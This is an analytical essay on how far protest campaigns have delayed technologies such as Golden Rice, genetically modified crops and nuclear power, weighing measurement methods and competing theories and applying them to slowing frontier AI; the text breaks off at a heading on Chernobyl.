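# How much organized campaigns have delayed technologies, and what that predicts for AI

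## What counts as a delay, and how to measure one

Since the Second World War, citizens have organized against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, genetically modified crops, supersonic airliners, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, in the 2020s, the most capable AI models. They have marched, sued, lobbied, called boycotts and put measures on the ballot. Some of these technologies reached the public years late, a few never reached certain countries, and others spread roughly on schedule. It is harder to say how much of the lateness the campaigns caused, because cost overruns, accidents, engineering trouble and party politics also slow technologies down, often in the same years and places as the protests.

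Both sides have reasons to exaggerate how much a campaign delayed a technology. People join a movement more readily if they think it wins, and Meyer (2000), in *Claiming Credit*, treats the popular story of a movement's influence as a resource for the next mobilization, whatever scholars later conclude about the facts. Activists do not always claim credit, though. Meyer cites interviews with leading opponents of US intervention in Central America in the 1980s, most of whom were harshly self-critical about a campaign that probably did shift policy. A technology's backers may exaggerate because blaming activists for a delay deflects blame from the developers.

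Accounts of the same delay can differ widely, as they do for Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. In *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, David Ropeik wrote that the rice was technically ready by 2002. He blamed its opponents for a delay that two economists had estimated led to the loss of 1.42 million life years in India alone. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, the anthropologist Glenn Stone argued that activists had little to hold up, because in 2016 the rice had still not succeeded in Philippine test plots and nobody had submitted it for approval. *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice'?* (2016), from the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favors modified crops, disputes this. Much of the disagreement is about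 when to start counting. By 2016 the rice was fourteen years late if it had been ready in 2002, as Ropeik wrote, but not yet late if it still wasn't ready, as Stone argued.

The cases that scholars study are also unrepresentative. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviews 45 journal articles covering 54 movements, more than half of them large American ones. For the three movements with the most press coverage (labor, Black civil rights and feminism), 12.5 percent of the analyses found weak influence or none. For all the others, 43 percent found weak, no or negative influence. Technology cases may also be biased in the opposite direction. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas points out that machines and weapons nobody built tend to get little attention, so some successful restraint is forgotten. An average over the well-known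 cases therefore needs correcting before anyone uses it as a forecast.

### What an organized campaign is

An organized campaign is sustained, coordinated action by people outside government to stop, slow or restrict a technology. Its tools include protest, lawsuits, lobbying, boycotts and ballot measures. Many protests are too brief to qualify. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1.2 million protest events from 1980 to 2020 and found that even runs of protest on more than ten consecutive days in the same country lasted only 16 days on average. Power stations and crop varieties take years to bring into use, so a campaign against one usually needs an organization that can keep filing lawsuits after the protests end.

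Companies also lobby against technologies, typically a rival's. Amenta and colleagues leave business and professional groups out of their definition of a political movement because such groups are already political insiders. The exclusion matters when companies and movements push for the same outcome, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-thinning chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of short case studies, describes a consumer boycott that Friends of the Earth ran against CFCs. But by the mid-1980s DuPont, a major producer, had realized that global regulation could open a more profitable market for substitutes, and it supported the 1987 treaty that cut CFC use. Only the boycott counts as a campaign, so any estimate of its effect has to leave out whatever DuPont's change of interest achieved.

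Scientists and firms also hold back by themselves. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but declined because it would harm others. Such cases can be hard to separate from the effects of a campaign, because campaigners can influence a decision before they do anything visible. In September 2011 the researchers behind SPICE, a planned test of equipment for cooling the planet with reflective particles, postponed it partly because they expected opposition, as Harrison notes. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the case for self-restraint alone, because the campaigners' open letter came out later the same day and the lead scientist eventually blamed the test's cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

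### Four things people call a delay

An observed delay is the time between when a technology was ready or scheduled for use in a place and when people there used it. The term covers events of very different sizes.

The smallest kind of delay holds up a single project. Campaigners look for a veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal can halt a project or product, such as a regulator, a zoning board, a court or a legislature. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden as a dry run for another reflective-particle experiment. The veto point was the project's own advisory committee, which put the flight on hold about a month after the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups published a letter against it.

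Governments can go further and keep a product out of a whole country. A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals or construction. It is "de facto" when approvals stop without a formal ban, as they did for genetically modified crops in Europe by 1999. Some moratoria follow a trigger event, which is an accident, scandal or discovery that quickly turns public attention or opinion against a technology. The Fukushima reactor meltdowns of 2011 were such an event for nuclear power in Germany.

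A national halt does not necessarily slow a technology's spread worldwide, because the blocked activity may move to another place, firm or country. This is called displacement. For example, if a seed company loses its market in one country but plants the same area elsewhere, the technology is delayed only in the first country.

These delays are separate from slower progress in the technology itself. Development means creating a technology or a more capable version of it, and deployment means putting it into use. A ban on sales delays deployment directly, but it delays development only if the lost income, sites or people would have been used to make the next version. Slower development also leaves much less evidence, because an invention that nobody has made yet has no launch date to measure a delay against.

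Long delays also happen without any campaign, and Maas lists several in Verfassungsblog. Weavers had worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Early neural networks may have been delayed by decades because attention and money had gone to a different approach to AI. The attributable delay is the part of an observed delay that would not have happened without the campaign, and it can be zero even when the observed delay lasts decades.

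### Putting a number on it

To find the part of a delay attributable to a campaign, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened in the same place over the same years without the campaign. Social scientists call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. Giugni and Bosi (2012), in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, consider it the most fundamental problem in their field, and it arises even in cases that look easy. In 1995 Greenpeace called a boycott of Shell over the company's plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Sales fell and Shell gave in within weeks. Yet Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, does not rule out that someone else, such as a politician, tipped the decision.

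Since certainty is rarely available, it makes sense to work with probabilities:

expected attributable delay = (probability of the halt with the campaign − probability of the halt without it) × length of the halt

For a worldwide figure, multiply the result by the share of world activity that the halt affects, after subtracting the part that moves elsewhere.

Suppose a country with 20 percent of the world's planned capacity in a new type of chemical plant halts construction for five years. Campaigners had fought the plants, but costs were also rising and the finance minister had never liked the subsidies. If the campaign raised the chance of a halt from 20 to 60 percent, the expected delay attributable to it is 0.4 × 5 = 2 years, rather than the full five. If three quarters of the blocked capacity is built abroad instead, only a quarter of the 20 percent, or 5 percent of world capacity, is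 held back. The worldwide delay is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. It would have been nearly five months with no displacement and zero with complete displacement.

The first factor, the difference between two probabilities, is Harrison's measure. Harrison puts it at 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops and 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power. These are informed guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests. Even if the German range is right, it leaves the estimated delay uncertain by a factor of three, and disagreement about how long the halt lasted or what moved abroad would add to that uncertainty.

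The formula also assumes that a halt lasts equally long with or without a campaign, but campaigners may well prolong one that would have happened anyway. If the invented country's halt would have lasted two years without them, the calculation becomes 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.6 years. If a halt has not ended yet, only its minimum length is known. The world share suits deployment better than development. Stopping the leading laboratory in a field may barely delay the technology if a second one is a month behind, or delay it a great deal if nobody else can do the work, and the laboratory's share of total activity cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

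### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The length of a halt is usually on record, but researchers have to estimate how probable the halt would have been without the campaign. They have three main ways of doing this.

One way to measure a delay is to compare similar places with and without a campaign. The usual error is to compare places that were never similar. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains that the gap in employment between states with high and low minimum wages does not show what would happen if a state with a low minimum raised it, because minimum wages are not assigned at random. Campaigns also don't arise at random. They grow where people already dislike the technology, and those places are the most likely to reject it even without a campaign.

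Weather partly solves this problem. Rain keeps protesters at home more or less by chance, so researchers compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. *Do Protests Work?*, a review whose author has donated to a group that organizes AI protests, checks such studies by testing whether rain on other dates appears to have just as large an effect. A study of the 2009 Tea Party rallies passed because rain on almost none of 627 other dates had so large an apparent effect. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed because it found statistically significant apparent effects in six of nine comparison periods, and the reviewer excluded it. The good studies mostly measure votes and opinions, though, which are hard to convert into years of delay. Comparing countries can also mislead when a campaign targets a technology. If a factory moves from the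 country with the campaign to the country without one, the campaign has affected both, and the gap between them overstates what it stopped.

Time-series studies follow one place over many years to test whether policy changes after protest rises. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, did this for American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements and found little, if any, effect on policy unless protest coincided with political allies and favorable public opinion. The typical error is to miss a third factor that drives both protest and policy. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, gives an example. Women's movements in the United States seemed to have raised legislators' support for women's issues, until a study of 1956 to 1979 found that the growing number of women in paid work had boosted both the movements and that support.

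Researchers also have to decide how long after a protest a policy change can still count as its effect. *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) uses a lag of two years for environmental and military policy and five for nuclear energy, where policy changes slowly. These lags are reasonable, but they affect which protests get credit for a change. In the paper's data, Swiss antinuclear protest was high in 1986, but no policy change followed at the five-year lag. A change did follow at that lag from 1988 and 1989, when there was little protest. With a lag of seven or eight years, that change would have been credited to the 1986 protests.

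Historians' judgment is the third way, and for most technologies it is the only one available. A historian reads minutes, letters and memoirs to work out who knew what before each decision. This can catch things that statistics miss, such as a postponement a few hours before the protest letter that supposedly caused it. The typical error is hindsight, because the most vivid actor looks decisive once the outcome is known. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies past social movements for lessons, reports that historians disagreed about the causes in every case it examined. A loose definition of success adds to the problem. According to Meyer, the sociologist William Gamson's classic study of American protest groups counted a group as successful if its aims came about to any degree, up to 70 years later, even when others had pressed for the same reform. By that standard, very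 few campaigns against a technology would count as failures.

### The same terms applied to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with compute, the computing power supplied by specialized chips in data centers, which are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A zoning board can delay a data center, and a regulator can keep a finished model out of a country, but slowing the development of the next model is harder. Blocking one site slows it only to the extent that the developer can't get the same compute elsewhere and no competitor was about to train an equally capable model anyway.

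## Three views of what campaigns can do

Stopping one developer delays a technology only if no other developer takes its place, and researchers disagree about how often another one does. The inevitability view is that useful technologies arrive whatever their opponents do. The restraint view is that societies have turned down or postponed valuable technologies many times and could do so again. The conditional view, which comes from research on protest movements, is that a campaign changes policy only in combination with something else, such as allies in government, favorable public opinion or a technology whose economics were already poor. Few writers hold any of these views in its crudest form.

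### The inevitability view: useful technologies arrive anyway

The best-known recent case for inevitability is *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The book's starting point is that almost every foundational technology, from pottery to photography to planes, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution, the book counts 24 general-purpose technologies (ones that much of the economy comes to build on, such as electricity) before the present wave of AI and synthetic biology.

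The book adds to this record three incentives that push AI forward: rivalry between states, very large profits, and a research culture in which people publish what they find. Many governments and companies respond to these incentives, so if one refused to develop AI, the others would continue. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that any of them will refuse, because the technology is too valuable to give up alone. They also think a successful ban would be dangerous, since societies that stop developing technology have tended to become unstable and collapse. They expect calls for bans, boycotts and moratoriums, but think the world is unlikely to give up the technology.

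The book has an answer to the obvious counterexamples, which Harrison summarizes. The Ottoman Turks had no printing press of their own until 1727, Japan's shoguns closed their country to most of the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures. Suleyman's verdict is that "none of it worked", because all three societies took up the technologies in the end. That is fair if the question is whether anyone can keep a technology out for good. As a measurement of delay it is odd. Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, so the Ottoman lag was more than 250 years, far longer than any halt that a modern campaign gets credit for. (Rulers made these decisions, not campaigners, so they show how long a society can hold out and nothing about protest.)

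Harrison also doubts that electricity and the printing press are the right comparison for AI. Individual tinkerers such as Gutenberg, Bell and Benz produced many of the earlier general-purpose technologies, and some of those technologies are older than states. A handful of very rich companies build frontier AI, as competition between the United States and China grows. This difference weakens any predictions from the 24 earlier cases and could change them in either direction. With fewer developers, campaigners have fewer targets, but each has more money and more government interest behind it.

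Suleyman also leaves some room for delay. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) points out that inventors soon lose control of their inventions. Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping blind people, but to his horror most customers wanted music. If Suleyman is right, a promise that campaigners extract from an inventor loses value once other people can copy the invention. But he adds that decisions "at the source" can still shape what happens. Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of *The Coming Wave* describes a ten-layer program for controlling AI. One layer uses choke points "to buy time for regulators and defensive technologies", and another is agitation by social movements. This is hard to reconcile with a line Harrison quotes from later in the book, which says that even slowing down is not an option.

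In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a more careful claim, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. It is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so a different machine that does the same job counts. Bostrom argues that even if funders steer research away from one technology, progress elsewhere will improve instruments and general understanding. Eventually, someone will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route will become so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

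A toy calculation shows what this would mean for a campaign. Suppose general progress halves the cost of developing a technology every T years, and someone builds it as soon as the cost falls to what they are willing to pay. If a campaign multiplies the cost by k, through lawsuits, extra safety rules or the loss of staff, then:

delay = T × log₂ k

A campaign that quadruples the cost of a technology delays it by 20 years if the cost halves every ten years, but by only one year if the cost halves every six months. Both delays fit Bostrom's conjecture equally well, because the technology still arrives. To hold a technology off indefinitely, opponents would have to keep raising its cost as fast as progress lowers it.

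Bostrom doesn't present the conjecture as a certainty. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do it. Campaigners for a permanent ban are trying to bring about the second outcome, so citing the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute. Bostrom also leaves open when each capability arrives, in what order, and whether anyone uses it. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all.

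The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that somebody eventually takes the last step because states compete for military and economic power, and some technologies give their users more of it than others. A state that turns down a powerful technology loses ground to states that use it, and must then copy them or risk falling under their control. After enough rounds, powerful technologies are in use nearly everywhere, whether or not most people wanted them. The process resembles natural selection in that nobody has to intend the result.

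In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad describe the same pressure from the point of view of political leaders. Most states depend on technology from abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed its arrival, because a state that lags is vulnerable to attack or coercion. Leaders can therefore wait more safely where that competition is weak.

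Dafoe's version therefore allows delay in the short run, and Harrison notes that Dafoe also accepts that social groups have considerable freedom to steer technology on a smaller scale. Japan illustrates both delay and the effect of foreign pressure. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, counts the shogunate's firearms ban as lasting 250 years, during which no foreign power exploited it. Japan began to open within a year of the arrival of American warships in 1853. How long a state can hold out depends on how soon a rival can turn the technology against it. That might take a few years for a new weapon in a hostile region, but it might never happen with Golden Rice, since no country becomes more powerful because its neighbor doesn't grow it. Dafoe's mechanism gives no reason to think that campaigns against technologies like Golden Rice must fail.

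Harrison asks whether the long run means a year, a decade or 300 years. None of the three arguments includes a figure, and forecasting a delay depends on having one.

### The restraint view: societies have often said no

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is one of the essays that made slowing AI a respectable topic among people who worry about its dangers. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote it for readers who fear that someone will build a machine that takes control of the world. They could try to build a safe machine first, or try to keep anyone from building the dangerous one, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be. Grace thinks the second idea is so basic and obvious that it deserves at least some thought, and believes the field had dismissed it without giving it any.

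According to Matuschak's reading notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace complains that AI researchers apply a double standard, setting themselves wildly ambitious technical goals but giving up on slowing down because coordinating people seems hard. Grace's other main argument is that slowing down is more ordinary than it sounds, since safety concerns already hold back technologies of great economic value, including medical research.

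Writing in Time, Grace disputes the usual argument against a pause, that a reckless laboratory will take the lead if a careful one stops. Grace objects that this treats AI as a classic arms race, in which each side is better off arming whatever the other does. If a side that builds the AI is likely to be among its victims, it has a selfish reason to hold back even when its rival doesn't. That reason will sway the people in charge only to the extent that they believe in the danger. A government that expects AI to be powerful and controllable would still see an ordinary arms race.

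AI Impacts has written at length about three cases of resisted temptation: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A researcher who worked on such cases suggests that a long halt in AI could be undramatic, stifling one industry while the rest of society managed without it. The researcher's example is nuclear power, which was supposed to be the energy source of the future. Someone told in 1978 that no American reactor begun after that year would enter service until 2023 would probably have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming. None of these happened. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became unprofitable, and the rest of the economy kept going.

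In terms of the toy calculation, rules here raised the cost faster than progress lowered it. On the restraint view, regulation in the United States alone can slow invention worldwide, because most of the innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need skilled people, investors, reliable law and the prospect of profit. If regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually doesn't reassemble abroad. Countries that kept building reactors have mostly used types that engineers developed before 1970. Copying is far easier than inventing, so on this argument it is much easier to prevent a technology's first version than to stop an existing one from spreading.

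The argument has limits that its supporters admit. Most recorded worldwide halts have lasted around 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a halt could last a thousand. Most technologies never face a ban, and those that do tend to sound frightening. The reactor example also depends on the claim that regulation, rather than cheap gas or bad management, stopped the American industry. Historians of nuclear power dispute that claim.

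Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog covers a much wider range of cases. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee dropped plans for a national computer network.

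Maas thinks it is often a mistake to explain such cases away, as people tend to, by assuming that the technology was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than a calculation of each state's interests would predict, and often better than people expected at the time.

Maas's cases are good evidence that governments can decline a technology they could have had, but much weaker evidence about campaigns. Cost, treaties, bureaucratic infighting and changes of plan account for many of the cases, and Maas finds real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure behind only a few. A list of abandoned technologies also can't show how often governments hold back, because it leaves out the comparable technologies they considered and then built.

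People who agree that restraint is common can disagree about whether it is good. In *Tech Refusal Has a Very Long History*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, the geographer Thomas Dekeyser treats past refusals as a resource for rethinking technology today. Critics of environmentalism regret many of the same refusals. David Ropeik's charge that opponents of Golden Rice caused deaths makes sense only if those opponents were able to delay a useful crop. Blaming environmentalists for nuclear plants that nobody built likewise assumes that they could prevent construction. This agreement between opposing sides is not strong evidence that campaigns delay technologies, because both sides have reasons to exaggerate and would probably say the same thing if the campaigns had achieved little.

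### The conditional view: campaigns need help

Similar protest campaigns can succeed in one country and fail in another. One explanation is political opportunity, meaning the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to get results. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt developed an influential version of this idea in 1986, when he compared antinuclear movements in four Western democracies. He looked at how open each government was to outside demands, for example through parties and parliament, and how well it could carry out the policies it chose.

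A government's openness and its ability to carry out its plans affect what kind of delay a campaign can cause. An open government may agree to a moratorium. A government that is bad at carrying out its plans may reject the campaign's demand and still get little built, because opponents hold up one project after another at veto points such as courts and local permit offices. A government that is both closed and capable can ignore very large protests. Campaigns of the same size and budget might therefore cause a national halt in one country, years of project delays in another and no delay in a third.

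Giugni asks why protesters, a minority with little power, should have any effect on policy, and concentrates on two outside resources, political allies and public opinion. Some researchers answer with a direct-effect model, in which a movement wins by its own strength, through disruption or good organization. In an indirect-effect model, protest first wins over politicians or the public, who later bring about the policy change. Giugni favors a joint-effect model, in which a movement needs both strength and outside support at the same time.

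The indirect and joint models are easy to confuse, but they differ in timing. Suppose protests turn the public against a technology and then end, and parliament bans the technology three years later. That fits the indirect model. In the joint model, the protests would have to be going on while the allies or the favorable opinion were in place. Work by the sociologist Paul Burstein, which Giugni cites, casts doubt on the direct model. Burstein argues that apparent direct effects of protest on policy shrink or vanish once researchers take the public's preferences into account.

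Some invented numbers make the joint-effect thesis concrete. Suppose the chance that a government halts a technology depends on two things as follows:

| | No allies in government | Allies in government |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 5% | 10% |
| Campaign | 5% | 50% |

The campaign adds 40 percentage points if it has allies in government and nothing if it doesn't. If allies are in office a quarter of the time, a forecaster who doesn't know who will be governing should expect the campaign to add 10 points on average. That average describes neither situation well, and any forecast based on a typical campaign has the same problem.

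The table also shows why disputes over credit are hard to settle. Without the campaign, the chance of a halt falls by 40 points, from 50 to 10 percent. Without its political allies, it falls by 45 points, to 5 percent. Both groups can therefore truthfully say that a halt would have been very unlikely without them. Their separate contributions add up to 85 points, although together they raised the chance by only 45.

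Giugni's models are about politics, but weak economics can help a campaign in the same way an ally does. If lawsuits add 5 percent to the cost of a plant, owners who expected a 3 percent profit will cancel it, while owners who expected 30 percent will still build. A historian who looks only at the canceled plant could correctly blame either the lawsuits or the thin margin, since it took both to stop the plant.

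Giugni also predicts that environmental movements have the easiest task, antinuclear movements a harder one and peace movements the hardest. Governments resist most when a demand threatens what they see as core interests, because the issue involves money or power, matters in elections, or affects the national interest. They also have less freedom in foreign policy, where other countries limit their choices. If a government sees frontier AI as a matter of national security, a campaign to slow it would face a task more like a peace movement's than an environmental movement's.

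The conditional view can be too easy to confirm. Nearly every government contains someone who sympathizes with a campaign, so after a success researchers can almost always find an ally to credit. The theory is useful for prediction only if researchers define and identify allies before they know the outcome. It may also understate what campaigns achieve over longer periods. If an earlier wave of protest helped elect the allies, some of what looks like luck in the later wave was the movement's own work.

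### Where the views part

The views disagree most directly about who caused past delays. Someone who believes in inevitability can accept every halt on Maas's list and attribute it to rulers, cost or bad engineering rather than to protesters. On the restraint view, people who objected, either in the streets or inside the institutions, deserve much of the credit. Only the conditional view predicts that campaigns of similar strength will have very different results depending on who governs, what the public thinks and how profitable the technology is. The best test is therefore to look for strong campaigns that lacked favorable conditions and for halts that happened without a campaign. Nuclear power allows both comparisons because many countries considered it at roughly the same time.

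The views also differ on whether local delays add up to a worldwide one. Suleyman expects other developers to carry on, so nearly all the halted work would move elsewhere. The argument from clusters implies that often little of it would. Both could be right about different places. If most states get their technology from abroad, as Milner and Solstad say, a campaign's location may matter more than its size. A halt in a country that only adopts a technology affects that country alone, while a halt in one of the few countries that invent it could slow every country.

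Dafoe's mechanism predicts that states will override campaigns against technologies that bring power, and will do so sooner when rivals are close behind. Harrison reads the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power differently and concludes that geopolitical incentives are not overriding. The many abandoned weapons programs count against a simple version of Dafoe's argument. They are weaker evidence if the states that gave them up had a powerful ally to protect them, because a state gives up less security by refusing a weapon its ally already has. Neither the United States nor China has such an ally in AI.

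Finally, AI may be an exception. Software is easy to copy, researchers can work from almost anywhere, and AI earns money at every stage of its improvement. However, the most advanced models need specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Maas, who argues for taking restraint seriously, concedes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked it, and that these features were missing or weaker in AI. AI still seems to lack the first two, but public dislike has become easier to find since Maas wrote in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. The podcast episode with Dekeyser links to an article on growing opposition to data centers from both American parties.

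## Nuclear power: protest, accidents or cost?

In 1985 the world had 363 working reactors and the number was rising quickly, but by the 2020s it had reached only about 440. In the decade before 1985, opponents occupied building sites, sued regulators and demanded referendums, and people on both sides credit or blame them for much of the slowdown. There are two other strong explanations. Reactors became expensive just as demand for electricity fell short of forecasts, and three accidents frightened the public: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The United States is the best place to start separating these causes, because officials there tried to count the months of delay.

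### How opponents could lengthen construction

In the 1970s an American utility needed one federal license to build a reactor and another to run it. For the construction license, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, reviewed the design and the site. A committee of outside experts then reviewed the design again, and a three-member board held public hearings. Members of the public could join the hearings as "intervenors", demand documents and cross-examine witnesses. If they lost, they could appeal inside the NRC and then sue. States could also run their own reviews. A 1978 article in the magazine Regulation complained that many agencies could refuse a power plant but "no single body can give a definitive 'yes.'"

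Using these veto points took money. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, puts the cost of full participation in one case at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Amateurs did badly, as when a Carolina group without a proper lawyer agreed to a faster kind of hearing in 1974. The group didn't know that the rules for such a hearing allowed only evidence that was already accepted fact, so it couldn't present any of the journal articles it had collected on the effects of radiation.

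A lawsuit could delay many more plants than a hearing could. In 1971 a citizens' group fighting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal court that the NRC's predecessor was ignoring a new environmental law. The agency then had to write full environmental reviews for every plant it had licensed since 1970 and for every later one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, this considerably delayed all the plants then on order or under construction, including those nobody had protested against.

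Regulators could also change the rules for a half-built plant, a practice engineers call backfitting. Much of the design was still open to change, since engineers had typically completed only about a third of it when construction began. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for example, new fire rules cost about $1 million per reactor. Regulators wrote such rules, but campaigners sometimes found the problem. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, credits intervenors with first questioning the emergency cooling systems meant to keep a damaged reactor from overheating.

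Every lost month then cost interest, because utilities borrowed much of the price of a plant and earned nothing from it until it ran:

added interest = money already spent × ((1 + interest rate)^years − 1)

If a court halts construction of a plant for two years after the utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion at 12 percent interest, the utility will owe about $254 million more. The same halt before construction adds very little interest. Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay to a large reactor cost $8.9 million during licensing, but only $250,000 of that was interest. Another $6.1 million was inflation in building costs, which is a real loss only if those costs rise faster than other prices.

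A month's delay therefore hurt a utility most just before a plant opened. Diablo Canyon, in California, was almost complete in 1979 but stood idle while the NRC reconsidered the danger from an earthquake fault two miles away. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, notes that the plant opened about a decade later than first projected, after protests that drew record crowds and the state's governor. The protests don't explain the whole delay, because the fault was real and the NRC's own expert committee had kept pressing for new earthquake studies.

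### How many months the hearings added

In the decade before Ehrlich's study, the time needed to plan, license and build an American reactor grew from six or seven years to ten or eleven. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* blamed regulation for the overwhelming majority of a twelve-to-fifteen-year process and relayed complaints that intervenors were stalling. But *The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978), from the GAO, Congress's auditor, attributed four years to licensing and more than six to construction.

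Ehrlich looked at 24 projects that had recently received construction permits. On average, licensing had taken ten months longer than the NRC's target of 21 months. Public participation accounted for about six months of delay and unresolved safety and environmental questions for about another six, with some overlap between the two. If the safety questions alone would have delayed a project by six months, removing public participation would have saved at most four. The saving could be larger, though, because intervenors raised some of the safety questions. The NRC's records list public participation as a source of delay in only six of the 24 projects, so the average also depends on Ehrlich's judgment about informal pressure that the records left out.

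Cohen instead analyzed statistics on reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1973. Licensing took about 12 months longer when a well-funded group with lawyers intervened. The subject of the challenge mattered more than the presence of opponents. Challenges about severe accidents were associated with 18 extra months, and challenges about quality control, evacuation or security with 12. Procedural maneuvering had no measurable effect, which is evidence against the idea that intervenors delayed licensing simply by stalling.

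The licensing boards refused to rule on the accident challenges in every case, because they had no authority over them. According to Cohen, the agency still examined the challenged plants in more depth because it had no settled view of how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable. Intervenors almost never changed a design. They won major concessions on 4 percent of the issues they raised, and the only new hardware was cooling towers at two plants. But each month of licensing raised a plant's real cost by slightly under 1 percent, so a typical intervention added about 10 percent.

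The two studies agree more closely than they seem to. Well-funded groups intervened in about a third of Cohen's cases, so a 12-month delay in those cases averages about four months per plant across all of them, which matches the maximum implied by Ehrlich's figures.

Cohen's method could overstate or understate the delay that opponents caused. Opponents chose which plants to contest, and a reactor near an earthquake fault attracts legal challenges and also needs a longer safety review. Cohen counted earthquake issues among the accident challenges, so the 18 months probably includes some time that the regulator would have taken anyway. But the method misses delays that affected contested and uncontested plants alike, such as those caused by the Calvert Cliffs ruling. After allowing for the issues that intervenors raised, Cohen found that plants whose owners applied in 1968 waited about 11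 months longer than those from 1967, and attributed the difference to the ruling.

### Falling demand and rising costs

Utilities ordered about 30 reactors a year between 1972 and 1974. In 1975 and 1976 they canceled more reactors than they ordered. The accident at Three Mile Island can't have caused this decline, because it didn't happen until March 1979.

Ehrlich also examined 84 reactors under construction in August 1977. Their completion dates had slipped by 26 months on average, though the average plant was only 27 percent complete.

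| Cause of slippage, as classified by Ehrlich | Months per reactor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing construction | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labor and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC accounted for at most two of the five months in the government row. Courts and voters accounted for the rest, and campaigns probably had the most effect through them once construction was under way. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, so Union Electric could no longer finance its two Callaway reactors on schedule and postponed them. Most plants lost no time to courts or voters, but one young reactor in the sample lost 46 months to a state referendum.

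Campaigners may also be partly responsible for the finance row, if protests made lenders avoid nuclear utilities. Ehrlich found little sign of this. At least 19 reactors at 11 sites ran into financial trouble between September and November 1974, when capital was short throughout the economy. New York's utility regulator also found that a company's choice between coal and nuclear fuel did not affect the price of its securities.

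In 1989, auditors at the GAO listed the causes in a similar order. The 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed raised interest rates and lowered demand forecasts, then serious safety questions led to extensive new rules, and finally Three Mile Island hardened public opposition. If this is right, the accident mainly prolonged a halt that had already begun.

### What Chernobyl changed

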